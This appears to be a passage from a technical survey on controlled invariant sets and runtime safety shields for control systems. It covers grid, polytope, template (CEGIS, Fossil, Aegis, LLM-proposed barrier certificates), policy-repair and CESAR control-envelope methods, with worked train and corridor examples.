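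If part of the motion is unknown, the transitions between cells or grid points must also allow for modelling error. Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2020) estimate the unknown part from observed transitions and bound the error. Each grid point has a transition to every point the system could reach from it, given the error bound, the noise and the grid spacing. More data can only rule transitions out, so the invariant set never shrinks. The system collects data without leaving the current set, choosing the permitted action that leads to where the model is least certain. The method needs a known invariant set at the start.

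### Polytopes and implicit sets for linear systems

In a linear system the next state is Ax + Bu + Fd for fixed matrices A, B and F. If the safe set, the available actions and the disturbances are all polytopes (bounded regions defined by linear inequalities), then every Vₖ is a polytope too, and no grid is needed. But each round has to eliminate the action from the inequalities, which takes a lot of computation, and the iteration may never end, as in the example. Anevlavis and colleagues ran a standard toolbox on random polytopes. With seven or more state variables, it had not finished after several hours, and the set it had reached by then was not invariant.

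Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Checking invariance is easy if the polytope is described by a list of its corners. We only need to find, for each corner, an action that keeps the next state in the polytope, because any other state is a weighted average of corners and the same average of their actions works for it. In the example, the corners 0.5 and −0.5 use the actions −0.5 and 0.5. The state 0.25 is an average of these corners with weights 3/4 and 1/4, so it can use the action −0.25, which keeps it at 0.25.

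Iterations usually produce sets described by inequalities rather than corners, and a few inequalities can describe a set with a huge number of corners. A cube in 30 dimensions takes 60 inequalities to describe but has more than a billion corners. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (Villanueva and Houska, 2026) proves that checking invariance from the inequalities is coNP-complete, even without disturbances. It is easy to confirm that a set is not invariant when given a corner with no suitable action, but no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Computing the largest invariant subset exactly is at least as hard, because a set is invariant exactly when it is its own largest invariant subset. These are worst-case results, and particular systems may be much easier.

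Anevlavis and colleagues avoid iterating by describing the set implicitly. They assume that a suitable feedback makes the state depend only on the last few actions and disturbances, which is possible for every controllable linear system. They look for pairs of a state and a plan, which is a finite list of actions whose last part repeats forever. Under such a plan the possible states repeat too, so a finite list of inequalities can replace the infinitely many safety conditions. A state belongs to the invariant set if at least one plan satisfies these inequalities.

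In the example, setting u = v − 2x makes the next state v. If v is then held constant, the first action is v − 2x and every later one is −v, so the conditions are |v − 2x| ≤ 0.5 and |v| ≤ 0.5. Both hold at x = 0.5 with v = 0.5, and no v satisfies both when x > 0.5. These two inequalities therefore give exactly the set that the iteration approaches but never reaches.

The plan only proves that a state can be kept safe, and the controller does not have to follow it. An action is admissible if, whatever the disturbance, the next state also has a plan. At each step, the controller can solve a small optimisation problem to find the admissible action closest to the one that another controller proposes. Allowing a different plan for each extreme disturbance gives the full set of admissible actions, while requiring one plan for all of them gives a smaller set that takes less computation to search.

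Without disturbances, this method computed implicit sets for systems with 200 state variables in under half a second. For two to six variables, where the toolbox could still compute the largest set for comparison, plans of six actions recovered essentially all of its volume. An ellipsoid method recovered under 4% of it at six variables. With disturbances, the method was practical up to about 20 variables, and its sets were much smaller than the largest one when the disturbance was large. In a four-variable test with actions between −0.5 and 0.5, the set covered 91.8% of the largest one when disturbances reached 0.25, 10.5% at 0.30 and nothing at 0.35, although a nonempty invariant set still existed. The method misses these states because a plan fixes its actions in advance, whereas a real controller can react to each disturbance.

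### Grid shields in Uppaal Coshy

For systems that mix differential equations with discrete jumps, even finding which cells an action can reach may be undecidable. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) estimates the reachable cells by simulation. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an automatic tool within Uppaal, a toolset for modelling and verifying timed systems. The tool outputs a shield, a set-valued policy that a run-time component can enforce by blocking every action the policy doesn't allow.

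Their main example is a player hitting a bouncing ball, and the safety requirement is that the ball never comes to rest. Every 0.1 seconds the player chooses whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only if the ball is at least four metres up. The ball loses a random amount of speed at each bounce.

The user chooses the grid. The tool places evenly spaced sample states in each cell and initially keeps a cell only if all its samples are safe. For each sample and action, it simulates the system until the next decision and records the cell it lands in, repeating the simulation if outcomes are random. It then runs the fixed-point iteration on the recorded transitions and permits an action in a cell if every recorded successor is a safe cell.

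| Model | Cells | Synthesis time | Regions after compaction | Compaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Boost converter (a voltage circuit) | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

The boost converter took longer than the ball even though it had only a tenth as many cells, partly because its outcomes vary so much that the tool simulated each sample 20 times.

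Storing a set of actions for every cell wastes memory, since neighbouring cells often permit the same actions. The compaction algorithm, CAAP, starts from one cell and grows a rectangle in one dimension at a time. The rectangle may contain only cells with the same permitted actions and may not overlap a finished rectangle. If it takes cells from another region, the rest of that region must still form a single rectangle. When the rectangle can grow no further, the algorithm fixes it and starts the next. The resulting decision tree permits exactly the same actions as the grid, although it may not be the smallest tree that does.

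The shield would be provably safe if the recorded transitions were complete, but sampling can miss a rare outcome or a state between two samples. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested each shield on 10,000 simulated runs, none of which was unsafe. For the ball, this puts the probability of failure within a 120-second run below 0.053%, with 99% confidence. This is strong evidence of safety in the simulated model over two minutes, but it does not prove that the ball will keep bouncing indefinitely.

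The choice of variables can matter more than the number of cells. When Brorholt and colleagues replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, a grid of 1,300 cells was enough, synthesis took five seconds, and compaction left 79 regions. Energy is constant in free flight, so the new grid's cells follow the ball's motion instead of cutting across it.

### Probabilistic sets learned from data

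When large disturbances are possible but improbable, requiring a guarantee against all of them may leave no invariant set. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura et al., 2026) uses a weaker requirement. From every state in the set, some policy must keep the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a linear MDP, these probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights.

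This structure allows the probabilities to be estimated by regression. For a candidate set Ω, let p_N(x) be 1 inside Ω and 0 outside. Working backwards from there, let

pⱼ(x) = max over u of E[ pⱼ₊₁(x′) | x, u ] for x in Ω, and 0 elsewhere,

where x′ is the next state. Then p₀(x) is the highest probability of staying in Ω for N steps from x. The expected value is linear in the features, so least squares can estimate it from recorded transitions. The algorithm subtracts a margin for statistical error, removes states whose cautious estimate of p₀ is below 1 − ε, and repeats until nothing changes. At stage j, the set-valued action map permits every action whose cautious estimate is at least 1 − ε.

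The statistical guarantee holds for a set chosen before looking at the data, but the search uses the data to pick its set. The method therefore collects a second, independent dataset and tests the final set on it once. If the set passes, the requirement holds with the chosen confidence.

For N above 1, a learner cannot choose freely from these action sets. The test for each action assumes the best choices at all later stages, so a learner that takes a risky action at every stage can exceed ε, as the robot does by going fast in both rooms. The map therefore needs a compatible rule for the remaining steps. For N = 1, any permitted action meets the one-step guarantee, but with a 1% risk per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 100 consecutive steps is only about 37%.

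Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They removed the usual limits at the edges so that the car could leave the safe region, and used a grid of 200 positions by 30 speeds. They trained two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each with and without the shield.

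| Algorithm | Runs with no unsafe step, without → with shield | Runs that reached the goal, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 → 30 of 30 | 23 → 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 → 30 of 30 | 23 → 20 of 30 |

The safety gain is large and the same for both algorithms. The changes in reaching the goal go in opposite directions for the two algorithms and are small enough to be chance. The experiment sets the error margin with a tuning parameter that differs from the confidence level in the theorems, so the perfect safety record is an empirical result on one small task and does not test the guarantee.

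### What a grid costs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At the speed of the bouncing-ball run, adding a third continuous variable with 500 divisions would multiply the cells by 500 and the samples in each by three, increasing the run time from 218 seconds to nearly four days. Some systems have a structure that makes it possible to avoid this growth. For example, if a vehicle's actuators respond several steps late, the obvious model adds every pending action to the state. Liu and colleagues instead predict the state at the end of the delay and run the iteration on a model with the original number of variables. They then recover the largest invariant set of the full system by intersecting a few polytopes.

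A grid also needs bounds, and a system may leave them without violating the safety requirement. For example, a falling ball can exceed any chosen speed limit. Uppaal Coshy represents all states outside the bounds with a single extra cell, which the user can declare safe or unsafe. Declaring it unsafe makes the tool forbid hitting the ball when it is already moving too fast, which is sound but restrictive. Declaring it safe permits more actions but leaves the system's behavior outside the grid unchecked.

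Finally, each run covers only one set of parameter values. If the train's maximum braking falls from 1 to 0.9 m/s², the computation has to start again, unless braking is another grid variable, which multiplies the number of cells. The formula e − p > v²/2B covers every value of B, which is a strong reason to search for formulas that keep the parameters as symbols.

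## Templates and sketches for one controller and its proof

The formula e − p > v²/2B came from a short calculation. For most systems nobody can do that calculation, but an engineer can often guess the general form of the answer and leave the numbers to a program. The user supplies a form for the controller, such as u = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and a form for its certificate, such as a polynomial of degree 4. The synthesiser searches for coefficients for both. This produces a controller that picks one action in each state, and a proof that the controller is safe. Abate (2025) points out in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that a certificate makes it unnecessary to build a finite model of the system, which is the step where grid methods come to need a lot of computation. The methods below still need a number for each physical parameter, such as a pendulum's mass.

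### Propose, check and repeat

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, state the problem in this form:

there are θᵤ and θ_c such that, for every state x, the certificate's conditions hold at x.

Here θᵤ and θ_c are the coefficients of the controller and the certificate. They are quantified before the state because one controller and one certificate must work for every state. In the reverse order, each state could have its own certificate, and the proof by induction would fail because the invariant set could change from one step to the next.

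The conditions must hold at infinitely many states, which a program cannot check one by one, so counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) splits the work between two programs. A proposer finds coefficients that meet the conditions at a finite sample of states. A checker then searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. The checker is often a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. If no such state exists, the candidate is proved correct. Otherwise, the violating state is added to the sample and the proposer tries again.

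Suppose the earlier system x⁺ = 2x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.5 and safe set |x| ≤ 1, starts in |x| ≤ 0.4. We look for a controller of the form u = θx and an invariant set of the form |x| ≤ c. The invariant set must contain the starting states and lie in the safe set. From each state in the invariant set, the controller's action must satisfy |u| ≤ 0.5 and keep the system in that set.

| Round | Sample states | Proposal | Checker's answer |
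|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | θ = −2, c = 0.4 | Fails at x = 0.4, where u would be −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.4 | θ = −1.25, c = 0.5 | Fails at x = 0.5, where u would be −0.625 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | θ = −1, c = 0.5 | No violating state |

The final controller, u = −x, keeps the state at its starting value, and its invariant set happens to be the largest one. At x = 0.25 it chooses −0.25, although any action from −0.5 to 0 is admissible. The loop does not favor large sets. If the system always started in |x| ≤ 0.2, the loop could have stopped at θ = −2 and c = 0.25, with a valid proof for a set half the size.

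### Programs that guard a neural policy

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to neural policies too complex to verify directly. They searched for a simple program that imitates the network, proved the program safe, and used it to guard the network.

For a pendulum that must stay upright, the program sketch was θ₁η + θ₂ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. The search starts with both coefficients at zero and shifts them slightly in a random direction and its opposite. It simulates both versions and moves towards the one that scores better, where the score rewards actions close to the network's and heavily penalises unsafe states. The search produced −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes back harder the further the pendulum leans and the faster it falls.

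The invariant sketch is a polynomial E with unknown coefficients, containing every product of the state variables up to a chosen degree, usually 4. E must meet the original conditions for a barrier certificate, so it must not increase in any step of the system under the program. With the program fixed, these conditions are linear in the coefficients of E, so any average of two solutions is also a solution and a convex optimiser can search efficiently. If the program's coefficients were also unknown, they would multiply those of E and the problem would lose this structure. The method therefore finds the program first and the invariant second.

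When the optimiser finds no invariant, it returns no violating state, so Zhu and colleagues instead use an initial state that no proof covers yet as the counterexample. The loop picks such a state and tries to synthesise a program and an invariant for a region of initial states around it. If this fails, it halves the region's radius and tries again.

In the example, the state (x, y) of a Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear spring, starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. Both must stay between −5 and 5. The first program, 0.39x − 1.41y, has an invariant that excludes the initial state (2.249, 2), because the invariant's polynomial is about 1,129 there and should be at most zero. The loop then found a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant includes that state, with a polynomial value of about −164. Together the two invariants cover all the initial states. The finished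 controller uses the first program wherever the first invariant holds and the second program elsewhere, which is safe because a union of invariant sets is invariant.

At run time, the system applies the network's action if the model predicts that the next state will be in the invariant set, and otherwise applies the program's action. Without disturbances, this test permits exactly the actions in A(x) for that invariant set. The proof concerns a single controller, but its invariant can be used to build a set-valued policy with that controller as the fallback.

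Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables, running each 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. Without shields, the networks failed in eight of the systems, and the shields prevented every failure. Synthesis took between 41 seconds and 20 minutes. In most systems the shield rarely intervened, for example 65 times in five million steps for the pendulum. In the 18-variable system it intervened 93,703 times, and they judged 74% of those interventions effective. The programs alone were safe but slower than the shielded networks. CartPole, a cart balancing a pole, took 1,913 steps on average to settle under the program and 681 under the shielded network.

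The proofs apply to a model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds using Euler's method, a simple approximation that Zhu and colleagues concede can be poor for highly nonlinear systems. The invariants also come from a numerical optimiser, a type of method that Edwards and colleagues describe as numerically sensitive and generally unsound.

### Neural templates in Fossil 2.0

*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) uses neural networks as templates for both the certificate and the controller. The user specifies the equations of motion, the initial and unsafe sets, the number of neurons and the function each neuron computes. For example, five neurons that square their inputs give a quadratic certificate. The proposer trains both networks at once, penalizing every sample state that violates a condition.

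An SMT solver then checks the trained networks over the whole region. Since a single violating state gives the proposer little information, the tool adds random points around it and also moves from it in the direction that increases the violation. To make the check easier, the tool rounds the networks' coefficients beforehand, so rounding cannot invalidate a proof.

Many control methods search for a certificate first and choose the action later. Edwards and colleagues argue that guessing the controller instead makes checking easier. Once the controller is fixed, the checker only has to look for one state where a condition fails. If the action were still open, it would have to look for a state where every available action fails, and they expect SMT solvers to scale poorly on such questions. They add that neither approach is clearly better in general. With a guessed controller, the proof covers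 only one action per state, and the certificate may not give useful information about the others.

*Fossil 2.0* reports 26 benchmarks, each run ten times from different random starting points. Most succeeded in at least nine of the ten runs, and the worst, which had no controller to find, succeeded in five. Average times were under a minute. The systems that needed a controller had at most three state variables, and only one was purely a safety problem, while the others also had to reach or settle at a target. Actuator limits are also a weak point. The paper suggests discouraging large actions with a penalty during training, but the finished controller may still exceed the limits.

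### Linear sketches in Aegis

Evaluating a degree-4 polynomial at every step takes time and memory that small devices may lack. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces Aegis, a tool that uses only linear formulas. Its sketch computes a linear action K from the state and compares it with the network's action c. The shield uses K if the two differ by more than a threshold λ, and c otherwise.

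Aegis first estimates a linear model of the system by making small changes to the state and the action and measuring the response. A standard control method supplies the initial coefficients of K. The checker then computes the set of all initial states from which K keeps the linear model safe forever. Any other initial state is a counterexample, and the tool adjusts the coefficients to increase the reward from those states. For the pendulum, the initial coefficients (−1.9018, 0.9998) failed at an angle of 20° and a speed of 20° per second, while (−1.9126, 0.9889) passed for every initial state. Finally, an optimiser tries different thresholds in simulation to find one with no unsafe runs and few unnecessary interventions.

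| Average over eight systems | Zhu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs out of 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Added running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions | 473 | 313 |
| Synthesis time | 337 s | 112 s |

Without a shield, the networks had 79 unsafe runs in 1,000 on average. The reductions in time and memory hold for all eight systems. The gain in permissiveness is less consistent. One CartPole variant accounts for almost two thirds of the difference in interventions, and on three of the systems the difference was 20 or fewer. Both shields intervened in fewer than one step in 10,000 on average.

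The proof covers only K, but the shield also allows every action within λ of K. Only simulation supports the safety of those other actions, and it cannot replace the missing proof. For x⁺ = 2x + u with K = −x, setting λ = 0.1 allows u = −0.4 at x = 0.5, which moves the state to 0.6, where no controller can return the system to safety. At x = 0, the same λ allows only actions from −0.1 to 0.1, although the whole range is admissible. A fixed λ can therefore be too large near the boundary and too small in the middle.

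A threshold can be provably safe if the linear controller pulls the state inwards. With K = −1.5x, the next state is 0.5x plus the deviation from K, so the set |x| ≤ 1/3 is invariant for any threshold λ up to 1/6. Aegis doesn't make this check. With random thresholds, 117 runs in 1,000 were unsafe, more than with no shield.

### Language models as proposers

In all these tools the user still has to choose a good form. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model choose both the form and the coefficients. Its benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight variables, and 68 of them need a controller as well as a barrier certificate. The model first receives the most similar problem from a store of solved ones, then proposes a certificate and, if needed, a controller. A quick test on 5,000 sample states filters out bad proposals before an SMT solver attempts a proof.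 After a failure, the model receives the violated conditions and the counterexamples. It first adjusts the coefficients and later changes the structure of the formula.

With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. Adding retrieval, checking and refinement raised these totals to 90 and 46. Much newer models now exist, so the large gain from these additions is more informative than the scores. Of Claude's 90 solutions, 49 came on the first attempt, often helped by a similar solved problem, so the score partly depends on how similar the benchmark's systems are.

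One solution controls a system with four state variables that starts within 0.3 of the origin and must stay within 2.5 of it. The certificate is x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4, and each control law contains −3 times one of the variables, a term that outweighs everything else on the boundary. The controller can always push the state inwards because it has a separate, unlimited action for every variable. The problem is harder when actions are limited, as in a train with weak brakes.

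A language model's mistakes cannot invalidate the guarantee as long as the solver checks the original system. Taheri and colleagues let their verifier replace some functions with Taylor approximations, so a proof covers the original system only if it also bounds the approximation error.

### Repairing a policy that fails its proof

The methods described so far build a new controller. Two papers from November 2026 instead start from a trained policy that has failed verification and change it until it passes.

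*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees as policies, which choose an action by comparing state variables with thresholds. Its verifier computes, step by step, the boxes of states that the policy can reach. If a box violates the requirement, the method traces it back along the actions that led there and starts half of the new training runs from the earlier states. Training from the violating states themselves would be useless, because by then it is too late to recover.

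On a version of MountainCar with a 200-step limit, 53 of 60 runs produced a fully proved policy. Without counterexamples, the same loop produced 46, so most of the benefit there came from repeated training and checking. On CartPole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 without counterexamples. No CartPole policy was proved safe for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory, and the average return fell from 496 to 423. One policy with a nearly perfect return failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, and an ordinary test would almost certainly miss those failures.

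*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that repairs controllers without retraining them. It applies to controllers that assign one action to each cell of a grid. When verification finds a failure, ReachECO searches for other actions that allow the system to continue safely. If there are none, it goes back one step and searches again with a longer horizon. It keeps every safe continuation it finds, so it holds sets of actions during the search. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver then chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs together.

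In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. Their average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. On a smaller starting region, repair took 163 seconds when the method had no information about which states were already lost, 29 seconds when it collected those states as it went, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set. On Car2D, a driving task, the original controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations but failed verification. Changing 39 cells was enough to prove the controller safe. The original may have had rare failures in those cells, or the verifier's approximations may have been too cautious.

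Kresse and colleagues prove that their method always terminates, returning either a certified controller or "unknown". They also prove that, within the given cells and actions, an exhaustive search finds a repair whenever there is one that the verifier's approximations can certify. Few template methods offer such a guarantee, and this one still applies only within the chosen form.

### What a template buys and what its failure means

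A template replaces a search through all possible functions with a search for the values of a fixed set of coefficients. In a polynomial template, the number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree and the number of state variables. Zhu and colleagues varied the degree of the invariant on three systems, allowing two hours per search.

| System | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
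| Pendulum, 2 variables | 6 coefficients, none found | 15 coefficients, 23 s | 45 coefficients, 24 s |
| Self-driving car, 4 variables | 15 coefficients, none found | 70 coefficients, 24 s | 495 coefficients, 25 s |
| Platoon of 8 cars, 16 variables | 153 coefficients, 173 s | 4,845 coefficients, 540 s | 735,471 coefficients, none found |

Higher degrees also tended to give more permissive shields. Raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions on the pendulum from 40,542 to 30,787. For the self-driving car, interventions fell by only 4%, while the shield's overhead rose from 7% to 27% of running time.

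A template can also make the controller readable. An engineer can see what −12.05η − 5.87ω does and object to it. Readability drops quickly as the task gets harder. In a stricter version of the pendulum task, the controller has three branches, each guarded by a polynomial of degree 4 with more than a dozen terms.

The failures in the table have two different causes. The pendulum has a suitable invariant of degree 4, so the search at degree 2 probably failed because the template was too restrictive. The platoon's search at degree 8 failed because the solver ran out of time. The template was not the problem there, since a degree 8 template includes every polynomial of degree 4, with the extra coefficients set to zero.

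Some templates cannot prove safety for any controller, however long the search runs. Shi and colleagues tried to make Zhu's tool faster by setting the degree to 1, and it found no safe shield. A degree of 1 makes the function linear, and the states where a linear function is at most zero fill half of the space. If the safe set bounds every variable on both sides, that half always contains unsafe states.

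The fixed controller can also be the problem. The example system has no invariant set containing x = 0.4 under u = −2x, because that controller's action there is unavailable, but it has one under u = −x. Training can fail even when the controller has the right form. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly failed to train a linear controller directly for a pendulum with weak actuators, but quickly found one that worked when they let a neural policy guide the search. A solver can also keep a loop running after the loop has reached a valid answer. For example, Edwards and colleagues handle formulas with functions such as sine using a solver that may report a violation where a condition only comes close to failing.

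They conclude that their method is sound but not complete. Any certificate it finds is valid, but a failure to find one proves nothing about the system. Showing that no controller can keep a system safe requires an argument that covers every action, which iterating Pre provides. For the example system, the iteration removes every state beyond 0.5, so no controller of any form can keep the system safe when it starts at x = 0.6.

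## Sketches whose blanks are the conditions for each action

An engineer who designs a train controller usually knows how the train moves and what it can do. The hard part is working out when each action is safe. Kabra and colleagues built CESAR for this problem. The user writes a sketch of the whole system, leaving blank only the conditions for each action, and CESAR fills them in. The result is a control envelope, a program that permits each action under its own condition. Any controller that obeys the envelope is safe. Unlike a polynomial template, the sketch doesn't fix the shape of the missing formulas, and physical quantities such as the braking rate can remain symbols without numerical values.

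### The sketch and its two conditions

The user writes four things, shown here for the train.

| Part of the sketch | Train |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | A > 0, B > 0, T > 0, v ≥ 0 |
| Actions | accelerate (a := A) or brake (a := −B) |
| Differential equations | p′ = v, v′ = a, as long as v ≥ 0 |
| Safety requirement | e − p > 0 |

The controller picks an action, the train moves for at most T seconds, and the controller picks again. CESAR fills three blanks: an invariant I, which describes the states in which the envelope applies, and one guard for each action. A solution has to meet two conditions.

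- **Safety.** The invariant implies the safety requirement. If the invariant holds and the controller takes any action whose guard is true, the invariant still holds after every duration from 0 to T.
- **Availability.** In every state where the assumptions and the invariant hold, at least one guard is true.

Because the safety condition covers every duration up to T, it also covers the time between decisions. The availability condition rules out an envelope that is safe only because it permits nothing. A tool could still satisfy both conditions by setting the invariant to "false", because the envelope would then apply in no state. The difficulty is therefore finding a good solution rather than a valid one. Kabra and colleagues prefer solutions with larger invariants and, when the invariants are the same, more permissive guards.

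The envelope can permit only the actions listed in the sketch. The train's sketch lists full acceleration and full braking, so CESAR produces no condition for coasting unless the user adds coasting as an action. An action may set the acceleration but may not change any variable in the safety requirement, so no action can directly set the train's position to a safer one.

### The best envelope as a game

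The best solution comes from a hybrid game, which two players play on a system with both decisions and continuous motion. The controller picks the actions. The environment picks how long each motion lasts and when the game ends, and the controller wins if the safety requirement holds at that moment. Since the environment may stop whenever it likes, the controller can only win by staying safe throughout. Differential game logic is a language for such games, and its formulas describe the states from which a given player can win. (The logic calls the players Angel and Demon. CESAR's games cast the controller as Demon, while the later work on hybrid games casts it as Angel.)

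In one small game, the controller sets the velocity of a number x to 1 or −1, and then the environment chooses how long x moves. The controller wins if x is not zero at the end. It wins from every positive x by choosing 1 and from every negative x by choosing −1. It loses from x = 0 because the environment can stop at once. The game formula is therefore equivalent to x ≠ 0, which a computer can evaluate immediately.

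For a sketch with actions act₁ to actₙ, the best invariant and the best guards are

I* = [ ((act₁ ∩ … ∩ actₙ) ; plant)* ] safe

Gᵢ* = [ actᵢ ; plant ] I*

The square brackets describe the states from which the controller can win the game inside them by making the formula after them true. In the game, ∩ marks a choice by the controller, the semicolon means "and then", and "plant" is the motion, whose duration the environment picks. The star after the brackets' contents lets the environment repeat the round as often as it likes. Kabra and colleagues prove that I* is the largest controlled invariant set for the listed actions. Each guard Gᵢ* permits its action exactly where the action keeps the system in I* until the next decision. I* and the guards therefore give the set C* and the admissible actions A(x) from earlier, restricted to the actions in the sketch.

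A train cannot use I* directly, because its on-board computer would have to solve a game with an unlimited number of rounds before every decision. It needs an explicit formula, made of comparisons between polynomials joined by "and", "or" and "not", which it can check by putting in the current numbers. Such a formula may not exist for I*. CESAR therefore restricts the controller's moves until the game can be solved. If the controller can win from a state with the restricted moves, it can also win from that state in the original game, so a restriction can make the envelope too strict but not unsafe.

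### Braking for ever

Under the tightest restriction, the controller chooses one action and keeps it forever. CESAR can then replace the endless rounds with a single uninterrupted motion if the action is permanent, meaning that repeating it after some motion has no further effect. Braking is permanent because it sets the acceleration to −B, and setting it to −B again changes nothing, so many short stretches of braking amount to one long one. An action that lowered the acceleration by 1 m/s² each time would not be permanent.

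Under full braking the train travels vt − Bt²/2 metres in t seconds, until it stops at t = v/B. Braking for ever is therefore safe if

for every t from 0 to v/B, e − p − vt + Bt²/2 > 0.

The left-hand side is smallest when the train stops, so this reduces to the familiar condition

e − p > v²/2B.

Accelerating forever takes the train past e from any starting point, so it adds no further states. This formula therefore fills the blank for the invariant.

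For the acceleration guard, the train accelerates for up to T seconds and the invariant must hold throughout:

for every t from 0 to T, e − p − vt − At²/2 > (v + At)²/2B.

As t grows, the remaining distance shrinks and the stopping distance rises, so only t = T matters, and the guard is

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

The right-hand side adds the distance the train covers at its present speed, the extra distance due to the acceleration, and the stopping distance from its new speed. The guard for braking is "true", because braking never takes the train out of the invariant.

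At 20 m/s, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 1, the train may accelerate if it has more than 230.375 metres left. This agrees with the earlier table, in which 231 metres were enough for the whole range of accelerations. The formula holds for all positive values of A, B and T. If the braking rate drops to 0.9 m/s², the train needs more than 253.7 metres. If the braking rate stays at 1 m/s² but the controller decides only every two seconds, it needs more than 261.5 metres. If a user adds coasting to the list of actions, its guard is e − p > vT + v²/2B, which is 220 metres with the original values.

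The best single action may also depend on the state. In another problem, a sled slides downhill at constant speed towards a wall and can steer only left or right, moving sideways as fast as it moves downhill. Steering left forever avoids the wall if the sled's sideways distance to the wall's left end is less than its downhill distance to the wall. The same holds for steering right and the wall's right end. CESAR joins the two conditions with "or", and its guards also specify when the sled may still switch direction.

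### Fallbacks that switch

Some systems are safe only if the controller changes action at the right moment. Kabra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor. The robot can move only left or down, at constant speed V. The main corridor occupies −R < y < R, with y measured downwards, and extends right without limit from a dead end at x = −3R. A side passage of unlimited length leads down from it between x = −R and x = R.

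Moving down for ever is safe only in the side passage, so with one action CESAR finds only that passage. A robot further to the right can save itself by moving left until it reaches the passage and then turning down. It needs a decision while it is in front of the passage, which is 2R wide. Decisions may come up to T seconds apart, and the robot travels VT in that time. If VT < 2R, the controller is bound to get a turn before the robot has passed the opening. Otherwise the robot may slide past into the dead end, where both moves eventually hit a wall. With one switch allowed, CESAR's invariant is

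(y > −R and |x| < R) or (VT < 2R and x > −R and |y| < R).

For a passage 4 metres wide and a robot moving at 1 m/s, the part of the corridor to the right is controllable if the robot decides every 3 seconds, but not if it decides every 5. The guard for moving left is x > −R + VT, which stops the robot from entering the dead end before its next decision. The guard for moving down is "y < R − VT or x < R". When VT < 2R, a robot too far left to move left again has x < R, so it may always move down.

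CESAR computes such invariants one switch at a time. Let I⁰ be the set of states where some action is safe if the controller keeps it forever. Then Iⁿ⁺¹ consists of Iⁿ and the states from which the controller can safely reach Iⁿ with one more action. The controller commits in advance to a duration θ for that extra action. Since the environment controls the timing, the next turn may come at any moment from θ to θ + T seconds later, so the system must be in Iⁿ throughout that interval.

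A real controller acts more often than this plan assumes. Because of permanence, it can safely repeat the same action at each turn and continue for the remaining time. Kabra and colleagues use this argument to prove that every Iⁿ is a controlled invariant set, so the user can stop after any number of switches and still have a valid envelope. If one round adds nothing, no later round will either. For the corridor, I² equals I¹, so no finite number of further switches enlarges the set.

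One of the problems needs two switches between actions. A power station must deliver a quota of energy before a deadline without ever emptying its store. It can charge or distribute, but its last action cannot be distributing, because the store would eventually run out. With no switches, charging forever is safe if the quota has already been met. Allowing one switch adds the states where the station has enough energy stored to distribute first, and allowing two adds those where it must charge, distribute and then charge again.

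Relying on finite plans is a limitation, though. A car that must keep a constant speed on a circular track has to keep steering forever, so no plan that ends in one permanent action will keep it safe. Kabra and colleagues accept this because engineers normally expect a fallback to bring a vehicle to a safe stop, not to drive it indefinitely.

### Showing that nothing larger exists

An invariant I computed from a restricted game might miss states that a better controller could keep safe. To prove that it misses none, one can analyze the same game from the environment's side and find a set U of states from which the environment can force an accident whatever the controller does. If every state that satisfies the assumptions lies in I or U, then I is the largest possible invariant.

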